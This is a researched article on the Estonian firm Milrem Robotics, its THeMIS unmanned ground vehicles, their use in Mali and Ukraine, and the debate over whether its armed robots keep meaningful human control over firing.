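# Milrem Robotics: Estonian ground robots and the ethics of autonomous weapons

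## The company, its vehicles and where they have been used

Milrem Robotics is an Estonian defence company that makes unmanned ground vehicles for armies. Its headquarters and main factory are in Tallinn, and the Emirati state arms group EDGE has held a majority stake since 2023. Its main product is THeMIS, the Tracked Hybrid Modular Infantry System, a low tracked carrier about as long as a two-seat city car. Armies can load it with supplies, stretchers, sensors, mine-clearing equipment or weapons. Ukraine has more of them than any other country.

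An unmanned ground vehicle, or UGV, is a land vehicle with no one aboard. A person may drive it by remote control, its own software may drive it, or the two may share the work. Army Guide, a reference site on land weapons, defines a UGV only by the absence of a human on board. A remote weapon station is a powered mount for a gun or missile launcher, which an operator aims and fires from a distance using its cameras. A lethal autonomous weapon is a weapon system that selects and attacks people or other targets without meaningful human control, though states still dispute the exact definition. Most of the THeMIS vehicles used in war left the factory unarmed. A THeMIS with a machine gun on a remote weapon station is an armed robot, but it is not an autonomous weapon as long as a person picks each target and fires.

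### The company since 2013

Kuldar Väärsi founded Milrem in 2013, and work on a robot vehicle began in late 2014. For a while he divided his attention between robots and a repair business, Milrem LCM, which maintained armoured vehicles for the Estonian Defence Forces. The Finnish arms maker Patria held 60 per cent of Milrem LCM. In 2018 Milrem Robotics sold the other 40 per cent to another Estonian company, Mootor Grupp, and Väärsi focused on robots, according to Polygon Journal's *Patria’s Partner in Estonian Milrem LCM Changes* (2018).

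The first THeMIS appeared in public at DSEI, the London arms fair, in 2015. It was much lighter than today's model. Army Guide lists it at 700 kg empty, with a 700 kg payload and eight hours of running time. Roughly a decade later, shortly before the company launched its first wheeled combat vehicle, Shephard Media's *Milrem to unveil new 8x8 UGV as THeMIS backlog grows* reported that more than 200 THeMIS were on order or delivered across 20 countries. The Tallinn factory now has a stated capacity of more than 500 a year, well above the company's known rate of deliveries. A second assembly line opened in the Netherlands in June 2026.

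Väärsi still runs the company, although a company release of October 2024 called him only "founder and shareholder". Around him, Milrem has brought in senior people from the Estonian defence establishment. General Riho Terras, a former commander of the Estonian Defence Forces, took charge of Milrem's defence division in January 2019, according to The Baltic Course's *Former Estonian defense chief to start work in defense industry co Milrem* (2019). By the time of the sale to EDGE he chaired the supervisory board, according to the law firm Sorainen. Postimees' *Estonia's former chief of defense joins Milrem Robotics* reports that his successor as commander, Martin Herem, left that post in June 2024 and then joined Milrem as an adviser. Kusti Salm, once the top civil servant in the defence ministry, joined the supervisory board in October 2024, according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *Kusti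 Salm joins Milrem Robotics Supervisory Board* (2024). Because two successive heads of the armed forces that first took THeMIS abroad later went to work for its maker, Estonian praise for the vehicle is less independent than it looks, though not necessarily wrong.

### THeMIS

THeMIS is a series hybrid. A diesel engine turns a generator, which supplies a battery pack and electric motors, and only the motors drive the tracks. Milrem Robotics' *Product Brochure* explains that the engine can be small and run near its most efficient speed because it never has to meet peaks in demand itself. The operator can also switch the engine off and drive quietly on battery power for up to an hour and a half. With the engine running, the vehicle can operate for up to 15 hours.

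Published weights and payloads differ. An undated Milrem Robotics data page lists the basic version, THeMIS Cargo, at 1,650 kg, with a rated payload of 750 kg and a maximum payload of 1,200 kg. The vehicle is 247 cm long, 204 cm wide and 117 cm high. It reaches 20 km/h, turns on the spot, climbs a 60 per cent slope and crosses a gap of 90 cm. Tom Barton of the defence publisher Janes, describing an armed display model in *Eurosatory 2026* (June 2026), listed a combat weight of 1,697 kg. *Milrem's UGV land-grab* (2026), a blog post from Nexithon Technologies, lists 1,815 kg without a source. Some of the difference probably comes from what each writer counts as part of the vehicle.

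How far away an operator can be also depends on the equipment. The Cargo data page lists a line-of-sight control range of up to 1.5 km, and the brochure lists up to 10 km. Milrem has since added Starlink satellite links to some vehicles, which would remove the radio range limit if they keep working under jamming.

The load deck is modular, so one chassis serves for very different jobs. Milrem Robotics sorts them into four families:

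- Cargo carries supplies, most NATO stretchers or a mortar of up to 81 mm.
- Observe carries cameras, a drone on a cable, a battlefield radar, a radio relay or jamming equipment.
- Support clears routes and deals with mines and improvised bombs, and also serves police units in riots and counter-terrorism.
- Combat carries machine guns, a 40 mm automatic grenade launcher, cannon of 20 to 30 mm, or anti-tank missiles.

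The family name does not reliably indicate whether a vehicle has a gun. Milrem also offers light remote weapon stations on its Support and Observe vehicles, and a customer can bolt one to a Cargo vehicle after delivery. An optional software kit adds self-driving functions such as following a planned route.

### Type-X, HAVOC and Multiscope

Milrem unveiled Type-X in 2020. Unlike THeMIS, which accompanies infantry, it is meant to accompany tanks. The tracked vehicle weighs 12 tonnes, is six metres long, carries a payload of 4.1 tonnes and can reach 80 km/h on roads. It has a main gun of 30 to 50 mm, like a crewed infantry fighting vehicle. Milrem later renamed the improved design the Tracked Robotic Combat Vehicle. Kemp (2026) calls it Vector in *Milrem outlines plans for Havoc and Vector*.

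HAVOC is an eight-wheeled vehicle with a similar role. Milrem showed it as a concept at the IDEX fair in Abu Dhabi in February 2025, according to Baltic News' *Estonia’s Milrem launches HAVOC 8×8 robotic combat vehicle (RCV)*. It also has a hybrid drive, and Väärsi presented it as a fast carrier for large-calibre weapons in Estonian World's *Estonian robotics company Milrem unveils a new 8×8 combat vehicle*. In June 2026 Milrem exhibited it in Paris with a turret from the American firm Moog that takes medium-calibre cannon or missile launchers, according to the Israeli reporter לוי (2026) in *רכבי קרב מפלצתי בלי חיילים*. Both large vehicles are still some way from service, and Kemp reported in March 2026 that Milrem was aiming for production versions before the end of the decade.

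Multiscope is the civilian counterpart of THeMIS. Milrem sells it for forestry, municipal work and firefighting, and describes the firefighting uses in the most detail. One version sprays 3,000 litres of water or foam a minute while dragging four pressurised hoses, and another lays hose where larger vehicles cannot go.

### Mali

THeMIS first went to a conflict zone in 2019, with Estonian soldiers in Mali who were serving in Operation Barkhane, the French-led campaign against jihadist groups in the Sahel. Milrem's export director, Gert Hankewitz, confirmed the deployment to Janes that spring. According to Rovery in *UMEX 2020*, the system covered more than 1,000 km over sand and rock, in temperatures above 50 °C. No report of the deployment describes the vehicle as armed.

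The Mali deployment therefore showed that the machine could survive heat and rough terrain, but it was a weaker test of its military worth. Jüri Pajuste, who led the deployment, is Milrem's director of defence research and development and has also led its project in Ukraine, according to his biography at the Estonian think tank ICDS, *Jüri Pajuste*. The distance and temperature figures appeared in coverage of an arms fair where Milrem was showing the latest model.

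### Ukraine

The first vehicles reached Ukraine in 2022, and Germany paid for most of the early ones. By about January 2024 Milrem had completed a delivery of 14, none of them armed. Seven were for cargo and casualty evacuation, and seven carried equipment from the French company CNIM for clearing routes and mines, according to Shephard Media's *THeMIS UGVs successful in Ukraine as local development approaches*.

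In January 2025 Milrem announced that it would supply its first armed THeMIS to Ukraine, with a grenade launcher whose tests were due to finish the following month (Santos, *Milrem Robotics reveals armed UGV to be supplied to Ukraine*). In August 2025 it announced that the Ukrainian firm Frontline had fitted a THeMIS with its Buria remote weapon station, which carries a 40 mm automatic grenade launcher. Neither announcement describes an armed THeMIS firing in combat.

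Milrem fell well short of its first target for Ukraine. Paul Clayton, a retired British colonel and Milrem's director of industrial partnerships, said in January 2025 that the company intended to have 200 vehicles there by the end of that year, from a planned plant inside the country. In September he told visiting journalists in Tallinn that 15 were in Ukraine, all paid for by Germany, and that more than 100 others would follow from the end of the year. According to Fiorenza's *Ukraine conflict*, most of the 15 hauled cargo, including ammunition, and some worked as engineer vehicles.

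Deliveries then sped up. By early March 2026 Ukraine had received 70 vehicles, and Milrem expected the total to reach 150 by the end of the year. A company official told Kemp that 90 per cent of the vehicles going to Ukraine were the basic version for carrying cargo and casualties, though Ukrainian units might modify them on arrival. This means no one can tell from the factory's records how many THeMIS in Ukraine now carry weapons.

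Much of the new supply comes from the Netherlands. On 4 June 2026 Milrem announced an assembly line at Born, in the Netherlands, which it runs with the local company VDL Defentec. *Dutch plant for combat-zone robots offers fresh supply pipeline for Ukraine* (Sprenger, 2026) reported that the line had already produced its first THeMIS, part of a run of more than 100 that the Netherlands has pledged to Ukraine. On 13 November 2026 the Ukrainian news outlet RBC-Ukraine asked Raul Rikk, Milrem's director of capability development, whether the goal of more than 150 by the end of the year still stood. He answered that nothing had changed but gave no running total (РБК-Україна, *Що відбувається після підпалу на замовлення РФ*). The goal is at least plausible, since the total rose from 15 to 70 in under six months, about ten vehicles a month, and going from 70 to 150 by the end of December requires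 about eight a month.

Sprenger reports Milrem's claim that Ukrainian soldiers have found its vehicles reliable and effective in combat. *How Milrem is redefining tactical autonomy with next gen UGVs*, a Calibre Defence article that reads like promotion, describes THeMIS still delivering supplies in the season of deep mud, when trucks and tanks had stopped. Clayton said that Russia had offered a bounty for a captured THeMIS and had obtained one, though battle damage had stripped it of its equipment. A bounty would suggest that Russia valued the vehicle, but this account also comes from Milrem.

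Losses are the closest thing to a hard measure of how well the vehicles have performed. Kemp reported in March 2026 that two of the vehicles in Ukraine were believed to be out of service, one of them after a hit from a first-person-view drone, a small aircraft that its pilot steers through an onboard camera. Two out of 70 is a low loss rate for a front where drones attack anything that moves, but most of the 70 had been in the country for less than six months. Without mission counts from Ukrainian units, it is hard to tell whether the vehicles survive well or units kept them away from the most dangerous places. The fleet is also small by Ukrainian standards. Defense News reported in April 2026 that Ukraine was to field 25,000 ground robots, and 150 vehicles would be 0.6 per cent of that total.

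### The fire in Tallinn

On the night of 15 August 2026, a fire broke out at a building Milrem uses in Tallinn. Firefighters soon controlled the fire, which did little damage. Latvian authorities detained two Latvian citizens on 17 August and a third the next day, and handed all three to Estonia in mid-September. Searches of places linked to the suspects turned up data storage devices and items they may have used to start the fire, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia’s security service says Russia ordered Milrem arson* (2026).

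On 29 September the Estonian government blamed Russia for the attack. It said intelligence from its Internal Security Service gave it grounds to state "with full confidence" that Russian special services had commissioned it, according to ERR News' *Estonia* (2026). The service said the method matched other sabotage carried out in Europe on Russia's behalf. Estonia summoned the Russian chargé d'affaires. The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the accusation unfounded and unsubstantiated, according to ABC News' *Estonia blames Russia for arson attack on defense company* (2026), an Associated Press report.

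The fire and the arrests are well established. The publicly available evidence of a link to Moscow is the security service's word and the resemblance to earlier cases, and the criminal investigation was still open when the government spoke. The Associated Press has tracked around 200 incidents of sabotage and other hostile activity in Europe that officials and others have blamed on Russia since February 2022. Rikk told RBC-Ukraine that the fire would not delay deliveries and that the company was tightening its security, but he would not discuss whether production had stopped or for how long.

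### Other buyers, trials and the October 2026 agreements

In October 2026 Milrem counted 21 countries where THeMIS was either in operational use or only part of a robotics programme. Many of the known purchases fall into the robotics programme category. Estonia and the Netherlands jointly bought seven THeMIS vehicles in 2020 after long testing. Savage reported in *Sweden acquires THeMIS UGV for trials* that Sweden ordered a THeMIS Cargo with the self-driving kit in June 2024 so that its procurement agency, defence research agency and armed forces could experiment with it. Denmark had bought eight vehicles by January 2026, also for tests. In March 2026 American soldiers practised patrolling beside a THeMIS at the Grafenwöhr training grounds in Germany.

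The largest reported order outside Ukraine includes combat vehicles. *Milrem Robotics*, an unsigned company profile, cites Shephard Media for a $200 million Emirati contract from January 2024 for 40 THeMIS and 20 tracked combat vehicles with 30 mm cannon. It also reports that Japan ordered three THeMIS that April. An anonymous profile is weak evidence for either order, so both are best treated as leads to check.

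A claim also circulates online that THeMIS was used in the 2025 fighting between Thailand and Cambodia, but it includes no unit, date or place, and no strong source supports it. Thailand may own the vehicle, since Milrem's brochure appears to list the country code TH among its customers. The company also brought a THeMIS with a remote weapon station to a Bangkok arms fair in November 2025, according to ASD News' *Milrem Robotics Showcases THeMIS Combat-Cargo UGV at Defense & Security 2025* (2025). Neither fact shows that the vehicle was used in the fighting, armed or unarmed, and the claim should not count as part of its service record.

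In October 2026 Milrem signed two agreements that could move production well beyond Europe, the first with Hanwha Defence Australia, the local arm of a South Korean arms maker. Hanwha bought a THeMIS and, according to Nexithon, a second one for research in South Korea. It also signed a memorandum under which it may market, build and maintain the vehicle in Australia for the wider region. Milrem will contribute technology and engineering support, and Hanwha has an option to put Milrem's self-driving kit into its own Redback and Huntsman armoured vehicles, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Hanwha and Milrem Robotics to cooperate on UGVs* (2026). The two groups are also bidding together for a Romanian programme for unmanned ground vehicles.

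Five days later, on 12 October, Milrem signed a memorandum in Washington with Chugach Alaska Corporation, an American company with defence work in shipbuilding, aviation and logistics. Chugach would assemble, adapt and maintain Milrem's vehicles in the United States. 商傳媒's *Milrem Robotics攜手Chugach 在美打造無人軍事系統產線* (2026) explained that American production would also let Milrem reach customers through Foreign Military Sales, the programme through which the US government arranges arms sales to allies. Nexithon Technologies interprets the two deals as a shift from selling robots to selling the right to build them. That may be right, but both deals are memoranda, and neither commits an army to buy any vehicles.

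## What the robots decide for themselves: driving and firing

Hanwha may put Milrem's self-driving kit, MIFIK (the Milrem Intelligent Function Integration Kit), into its own armoured vehicles. The kit gives a vehicle autonomy of movement, which is the ability to find its way and avoid obstacles without a driver. Autonomy of targeting is a weapon system's ability to select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. A machine can have either without the other. A THeMIS that drives itself to a trench with ammunition has only autonomy of movement, while a fixed gun that fires at anything crossing a line has only autonomy of targeting. Milrem's answer to worries about killer robots depends on this distinction, since its software does the driving and people do the shooting.

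### How MIFIK drives

The kit first needs data about the ground. THeMIS can carry cameras and lidars, which measure distance with laser pulses, and software uses their data to distinguish ground the vehicle can cross from things it must avoid. This is harder off road than on a street, because a vehicle that stopped for every bush would make little progress. Mart Noorma, then Milrem's science and technology development director, told UST Media, a publisher on unmanned systems, that nobody could yet promise completely safe detection of people. He gave the example of a camouflaged soldier whom the vehicle might run over.

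The vehicle also needs to track its position. With satellite navigation, a receiver supplies the position and the software compares it with the planned route. Russian forces are good at jamming satellite signals, so Noorma named navigation without them as Milrem's first priority. In the method he outlined, motion sensors estimate how far the vehicle has travelled and turned since its last known position. Small errors add up, so the software corrects the estimate by recognising features in images from the vehicle's other sensors. Noorma was describing a development plan, and Milrem has not published how far a THeMIS can now drive this way before its position estimate becomes unreliable.

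Once the vehicle has its position and a picture of the ground, it can follow waypoints, the points an operator marks on a map. Milrem first showed this in December 2017 on a firing range near Tapa in Estonia. It showed further abilities in August 2021, at the first demonstration of iMUGS, an EU-funded project that it led. One THeMIS followed a person along a path with obstacles, and a second then followed the first between two waypoints (Valpolini, 2021, *Milrem Robotics demonstrates off-road autonomy*). According to Shephard's *Milrem demonstrates autonomous capabilities*, the operator ordered the second vehicle home and stepped into its path, and it stopped until the way was clear, then drove on.

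Van der Hoeven, in *MilRem Introduces Autonomy in Military Robots*, lists rerouting around obstacles among MIFIK's functions. Milrem tested it in June 2023 at trials run by the Estonian Military Academy. Over two days, specialists from six countries watched the vehicle drive on dirt roads, through high vegetation and in forest. *Milrem Robotics Excelles at 1st-of-its-kind Ground Robotics Autonomy Trials* (2023), the company's account carried by ASDNews, quotes Väärsi as saying the vehicle succeeded "even in the densest forest".

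Independent reports were more restrained. C4ISRNET's *The military robots are coming at some point* (2023) reported that eleven platforms took part and more than half were still prototypes. In *Estonian UGV trial demonstrates work done and work to be done*, an event official told Shephard that the trials had shown a high level of autonomy, but the organisers had not yet released their report. Neither Milrem nor the press coverage gave the number of times a person had to take over, which would be the useful figure.

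Norwegian researchers have since shown how hard it is for a robot to drive itself through forest. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) has worked on a self-driving THeMIS since 2019, using its own software rather than MIFIK. Thoresen, Baksaas and colleagues (2026), in *Development of off-road autonomy for unmanned ground vehicles*, tested it without predefined paths or precise satellite positioning. The vehicle coped with open ground and wide tracks but struggled in dense vegetation and narrow passages, where chance influenced its choices. The researchers judged their system not yet ready for operational use. Milrem's software may be better, but these results are a good reason to want figures before accepting its claim about the densest forest.

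The vehicles' response to a lost radio link is their least documented function. A vehicle with a stored route could stop, carry on or drive back, but Milrem has not said publicly which of these a THeMIS does by default. The return home in 2021 followed an operator's command. Milrem comes closest to addressing the question in a sponsored article it wrote for Calibre Defence. There it says that Ukraine has not lost a single THeMIS to jamming, thanks to encryption and robust communications, and that self-navigation makes the larger HAVOC more resistant to jamming. Neither statement describes what a vehicle does once the link is lost.

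Milrem also advertises "coordinated swarm tactics" for MIFIK. The closest thing to a swarm in the public demonstrations has been one THeMIS following another, and it is unclear from the phrase what the vehicles would decide among themselves.

### How a weapon gets aboard

The guns and missiles come from other companies. The customer chooses a remote weapon station, and engineers mount it on the vehicle and connect it to the power supply and data link. Cameras on the station send video to an operator, who turns the mount, aims at a target and presses the trigger remotely. A computer may steady the gun or correct for distance, but in this basic arrangement it does not choose the target.

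*Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019), a study of the arms industry for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, reported that THeMIS needed two soldiers to operate it, within line of sight and at most 100 metres away. Milrem now advertises satellite control from hundreds of kilometres away. An operator within 100 metres can check the screen against what they see with the naked eye, but an operator using satellite control sees the target only through the cameras. Human control then depends on the quality of the picture and the link.

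Singapore Technologies supplied the first station, ADDER, in 2016. The Belgian firm FN Herstal followed with its deFNder Medium, which fired live rounds from a THeMIS at the Tapa demonstration in 2017. The European missile maker MBDA mounted IMPACT, which combines two anti-tank missiles with a 7.62 mm machine gun. In 2019 MBDA presented a plan for a THeMIS carrying six Brimstone missiles, which jets and attack helicopters normally carry.

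Milrem developed TITAN, a modified THeMIS, with QinetiQ North America. It has extra sensors and hardware for autonomous navigation, and an operating system that accepts further software packages. In September 2019, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin fired live Javelin anti-tank missiles from it in a test, using a Protector weapon station made by the Norwegian firm Kongsberg. Both Milrem and QinetiQ gave assurances that humans would keep control of TITAN. QinetiQ told PAX that its policy prohibits any system that can fire without human intervention, and that only trained military personnel could make targeting and firing decisions on the armed version, Titan Strike.

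### One vehicle, two missions

Suppose a THeMIS with MIFIK carries ammunition to a forward position in the morning. In the afternoon soldiers fit it with a machine gun on a remote weapon station, and at night it patrols a perimeter. Milrem Robotics proposed this kind of patrol with its 2017 demonstration. The vehicle would drive a set route, detect approaching people or vehicles, and alert an operator who controlled the trigger.

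| Decision | Supply run | Armed patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to send the vehicle | Commander | Commander |
| Which route to take | Operator, by setting waypoints | Operator, by setting waypoints |
| How to steer between waypoints | MIFIK | MIFIK |
| Whether to stop for an obstacle or go round it | MIFIK, unless the operator takes over | MIFIK, unless the operator takes over |
| Whether a shape ahead matters | MIFIK, as something not to hit | Detection software, as a possible intruder |
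| Whether to alert the operator to an intruder | Does not arise | Detection software |
| Whether the intruder is a lawful target | Does not arise | Operator, under the commander's orders |
| Where to aim and whether to fire | Does not arise | Operator, through the weapon station |
| What to do if the link fails | Not public | Not public |

The vehicle drives the same way on the supply run and the patrol, but it detects people for different purposes. On the supply run, detection keeps it from running someone over, while on the patrol it is the first step towards an attack. The operator still decides on every shot, but software selects which people the operator is alerted to, and each alert suggests that the person is a threat. The software could flag a farmer walking home as an intruder.

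In 2017 Milrem demonstrated waypoint driving and, separately, live firing, but not this detection. It was less careful about the difference in its press release, where it called waypoint driving a first step towards "autonomous warfare systems", according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Milrem Robotics Brings Autonomous Warfare Capabilities to the Battlefield* (2017).

### "Simply not possible"

Two years later, when PAX surveyed arms makers, Milrem was more precise. Its spokesperson told Slijper that its autonomy work was "only for the mobility" of its vehicle. The spokesperson said the functions let it move between waypoints and avoid obstacles, so autonomous targeting was "simply not possible". Asked about the companies whose weapons are mounted on the vehicle, the spokesperson said that Milrem always chose partners who shared its values, which ensured that the final product adhered to them too.

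Only the first answer can justify the words "not possible", because it is about engineering, while the second is about trust. If MIFIK contains no software for choosing targets, it cannot choose one. But the customer buys a whole vehicle, with a weapon and perhaps other software from another supplier. Slijper reasonably accepted that the THeMIS of 2019 was far from being a lethal autonomous weapon, but whether it would stay that way depended on the equipment mounted on its deck.

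The Javelin missile that TITAN fired steers itself after launch, but the gunner first locks it onto a particular target, so a person, not the missile, chooses what to attack. Brimstone is a harder case because in one mode it can fly to an area that a person has set, search with its radar and pick out an armoured vehicle itself. Later versions add a laser seeker so that a person can mark the exact target. A THeMIS firing Brimstone in the search mode would carry a weapon that selects its own target, even if Milrem's software only drove the vehicle. MBDA's proposal was only a plan, but it dates from the same year as Milrem's statement.

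Milrem's sponsored article also lists HUNTER SP among the weapons THeMIS can carry. HUNTER SP is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles before diving into a target. It is made by EDGE, one of the "partners" and now Milrem's majority owner. The article does not explain who picks the target, so the listing doesn't show how autonomous the weapon is.

In 2022 Milrem launched a command system, built with partner software, for controlling air and ground robots together. Mönch's *Composite System Integrates Multiple UxV* lists "target detection" among the system's autonomous functions, along with planning routes to search for, intercept or shadow something. Detecting a target is different from deciding to attack it, but a product that Milrem sold under its own name now did more than help a vehicle move.

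At the Eurosatory arms fair in June 2026, Milrem showed a THeMIS with Slinger, a 30 mm anti-drone weapon station from the Australian firm EOS. According to the company's release, printed in EDR Magazine as *Milrem Robotics demonstrates robotic C-UAS and combat systems for Eastern Flank Defence* (2026), the system can "detect, track, and engage" drones more than a kilometre away. The release does not state whether a person approves each shot. A drone leaves an operator only seconds to respond, which is the usual argument for letting a machine fire by itself, and shooting down a machine raises fewer moral objections than shooting a person. But a 30 mm cannon can also hit people, so it matters whether the automatic functions work only against drones.

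An operator can also control the decision to fire but have too little time to think about it. The 2022 command system let one operator monitor and control up to six uncrewed platforms (Savage, *Eurosatory 2022*, 2022). With six platforms, an operator who divided attention equally would have ten seconds a minute for each. Its successor, ARCOS, launched in September 2025, also lets one person manage several vehicles and their payloads. It filters out battlefield data that it treats as unnecessary, according to EDR Magazine's *Milrem Robotics Launches ARCOS-Next Gen Command Suite for Collaborative Robotic Operations* (2025). This may well help a tired operator, but it also means that software affects what the operator knows when deciding whether to fire.

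Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) warned in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that "human-in-the-loop" was coming to mean a person who presses a "go" button with little insight into what the machine is doing or why. Nothing public shows that ARCOS operators work that way, but they would be more likely to if each supervised several armed vehicles.

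### The border plan

Milrem's plan for the border with Russia and Belarus would spread these decisions across more companies and armies. Hill (2026) reported on 24 September, in *Milrem aspire to lead allied UxS integration bordering Russia*, that the company wanted to lead efforts to link different nations' uncrewed systems there. It had presented a concept for the frontier at Eurosatory in June.

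Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *Milrem Robotics unveils EFDI solution* describes a robotic zone from Finland to Poland. Ground vehicles and drones would watch the border, and in an escalation, robots would engage the attacker first with direct fire and precision strikes. "Autonomous battle groups" would take on the most dangerous fighting while human forces mobilised. ARCOS would coordinate Milrem's vehicles within the armies' wider command systems. Väärsi argues that machines can absorb the first losses and "buy time for decision-making". Khomenko's *NATO prepares high-tech no man’s zone on its eastern border* reports that NATO is preparing its own largely unmanned zone on the same border, with autonomous weapons and AI-assisted monitoring. Milrem is therefore bidding for work the alliance may commission.

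In such a network, a Polish sensor might pick up movement, and software from a second country might label it an armoured vehicle. The command system would pass the label to an Estonian operator supervising several armed THeMIS, who would fire from the nearest one. MIFIK would only have done the driving, so the 2019 statement would still be literally true of it. But other software would have done most of the work of choosing the target before the operator looked at the screen.

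The published concept does not require that arrangement or define "autonomous battle groups". The phrase could mean vehicles that move by themselves while people fire every weapon, or it could mean more autonomy than that. The company should specify which it means if it wants people to believe its claims about human control.

The plan is also far from working equipment. FFI helped test a mixed group of vehicles, including THeMIS, for the European Defence Agency, the EU body for military cooperation. Its researchers had to build software "bridges" because different makers' systems could not connect, according to FFI's *The European Defence Agency tested unmanned combat vehicles in Norway*. FFI concluded that many practical and technological problems remained before such vehicles could use weapons in combat. Milrem nevertheless signed agreements with EOS, Hanwha and the Polish state arms group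 PGZ in the three months to June 2026, and at Eurosatory it added CNIM and the missile maker Frankenburg, according to Shephard's *Milrem expands partnerships as it outlines NATO eastern flank defence plans* (2026).

The 2019 statement still looks accurate for MIFIK, whose known functions all concern movement, though "swarm tactics" is too vague to judge. But it no longer describes what Milrem sells. The company now offers command software that handles sensors and weapons as well as movement, and it markets vehicles with anti-drone guns that can track their own targets. No public evidence shows a Milrem vehicle choosing and attacking a person on its own. But Milrem can no longer say, as it could in 2019, that its machines lack the ability, so the safeguard now depends on rules about how people use that ability and on Milrem's partners following them.

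### THeMIS on a list of AI weapons

Some researchers count THeMIS among autonomous weapons. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) propose a category called AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems, or AI-LAWS, which they want governments to regulate separately. Their table of examples lists THeMIS as a deployed "Artillery UGV".

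A system belongs in the category if it meets two criteria. It must need machine learning or similar AI to function, and that AI must bring risks such as misidentifying targets or failing in unfamiliar surroundings. The AI must also contribute to decisions or advice on the use of lethal force, "with or without human oversight". The second criterion makes the category much wider than the usual meaning of a lethal autonomous weapon. A system could qualify even if a person approved every shot, as long as AI had helped find the target.

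The paper refers to the THeMIS vehicles deployed in Ukraine, but most of them do not fit its description. They left the factory unarmed, and a person can drive them by remote control, so they do not need AI to function. The AI in a self-driving kit also does not help decide on lethal force. "Artillery" is an odd label too, for a vehicle that can transport a mortar or mount a grenade launcher but mostly moves supplies.

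The evidence in the paper is thin. The paper's text says only that THeMIS has autonomous navigation "and potentially targeting", and it cites two news items. One is a Forces News piece about the arrival of autonomous combat robots. The other reports that a US Army laboratory had acquired a THeMIS for research, which does not show that the vehicle selects targets. The table's caption is looser than the criteria. It covers systems with "unmanned or AI-centered capabilities", which includes THeMIS because it is unmanned. But the paper introduces the table as a list of systems that meet the criteria.

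An earlier paper may explain how THeMIS came to be in the table. In 2024 Simmons-Edler and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, stated without qualification that THeMIS was capable of autonomous targeting. They cited Milrem's product page and a 2021 paper by Mathiassen, Baksaas and colleagues, *Making the Milrem Themis UGV ready for autonomous operations*. The 2021 paper, from FFI's self-driving project, describes how its engineers modified a THeMIS to operate autonomously. It is evidence that the vehicle they bought needed extra work before it could drive itself, but it does not support a claim about choosing targets. By 2025 the wording had changed from "capable of" to "potentially", but the vehicle was still in the table.

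There is a better case for including some versions of THeMIS. If Slinger or a command system uses machine learning to pick out targets, and the weapon depends on it, that configuration could meet both criteria even if a person pulls the trigger. To show this, the researchers would have to name the configuration and document what its software does, because the same chassis carrying a stretcher would not qualify.

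## Meaningful human control: the company's pledge, its critics and Estonia's position

Milrem's main rule about its armed robots is that people must keep "meaningful human control" over them. The phrase means that people have enough influence over the use of force to guide it and answer for it. People in the debate over autonomous weapons rarely reject this idea, but they disagree about how much influence is enough.

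The operator of a THeMIS with a gun that can track drones by itself could approve each shot. Alternatively, the gun could fire unless the operator stopped it within a few seconds, or the operator could set it to fire at anything drone-sized in a chosen sector of sky and then leave. A person has influenced the use of force in all three cases. Most people would call the first arrangement meaningful control, as long as the operator could see and understand the target, and few would say the same of the third. The second is harder to judge, because a veto might give the operator real control when there is one drone but would be a formality with thirty.

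Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign that PAX co-founded, argues that people can bear meaningful responsibility for a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it. It makes little sense to blame an operator who could neither understand an attack nor stop it, and a machine cannot stand trial.

Governments have discussed the question since 2017 in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. They were still arguing about the wording when the group's last session opened on 31 August 2026, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. Turkey wanted to restore a sentence explaining that human control need not be constant or direct. The African states wanted human judgement to come before control and inform it. Ukraine's delegate said that judgement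 and control were "not absolute" and that the wording had to take account of how armies would really use such weapons.

Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), cared less about the term than about what it required. It objected that the drafters had deleted a call for the effects of these weapons to be adequately predictable and explainable to the people responsible for using them. This demand is sensible because an operator who cannot predict what a weapon will do has little control over it, even if they are the one who activates it.

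Some of the disagreement is tactical. *Reining in Autonomous Weapons* (Idarand, 2023), an analysis for the Estonian think tank ICDS, gives the example of China, which said in 2018 that it would support a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons. China defined these as only weapons that people could not control at any stage, that learned by themselves and that had indiscriminate effects. Such weapons would already be illegal, so the ban would add nothing, and it would not cover any other autonomous weapon.

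### Milrem's ethics policy

The company's pledge is in Milrem Robotics' *Policy of Ethical Development of Systems with Intelligent Functions*, a short document with five principles:

- Trustworthiness means safety and quality control over a product's whole life, and continuing dialogue with society and partners about ethical use.
- Quality of life and sustainability links the products to the UN's development goals, including gender balance and climate change.
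- Meaningful human control applies to all robotic systems, and to "all platforms and payloads".
- Ethical partnerships means working with clients and partners who commit to the same values.
- Commitment of all stakeholders means that Milrem welcomes suggestions and feedback from inside and outside the company.

The third principle contains the only outright ban. Milrem forbids its developers to create anything that could fire a weapon "without Meaningful Human Control". It also requires its staff, clients and partners to commit to the principle. The ban covers payloads, so it goes further than the company's older argument that its own software only drives the vehicle.

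The policy is undated. Milrem credits the European Commission's expert group on AI, formed in 2018, as its main influence, so the policy cannot be older than that. It probably dates from after November 2019, because PAX asked companies that year to share any policy on autonomous weapons, and its study quotes a written policy from QinetiQ but only a spokesperson's answers from Milrem. An archived copy shows the policy on Milrem's website on 4 May 2024, so it outlasted the sale to EDGE by at least some months. It is unclear whether the policy is still in force.

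### What PAX found in 2019

PAX chose 50 arms producers for their size or their work on increasingly autonomous weapons. It asked them whether they were researching, developing or producing lethal autonomous weapons or key components, and whether they had a position or policy to avoid contributing to them. Eleven responded, and eight of those answered the questions. Slijper rated 30 companies as high concern, 16 as medium concern and four as best practice. Milrem was one of the four, along with Leonardo of Italy, QinetiQ of Britain and Arquus, a French subsidiary of Volvo.

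This was a good result for Milrem, which Slijper called "rather clear" in its position even though it was central to the work on armed ground robots. Critics who cite the study against the company should mention that result. But PAX gave its top rating to companies that explained in their answers how they kept people in control, and it did not certify that those explanations were true. Slijper also noted that some of the four might still make weapons with a degree of autonomy.

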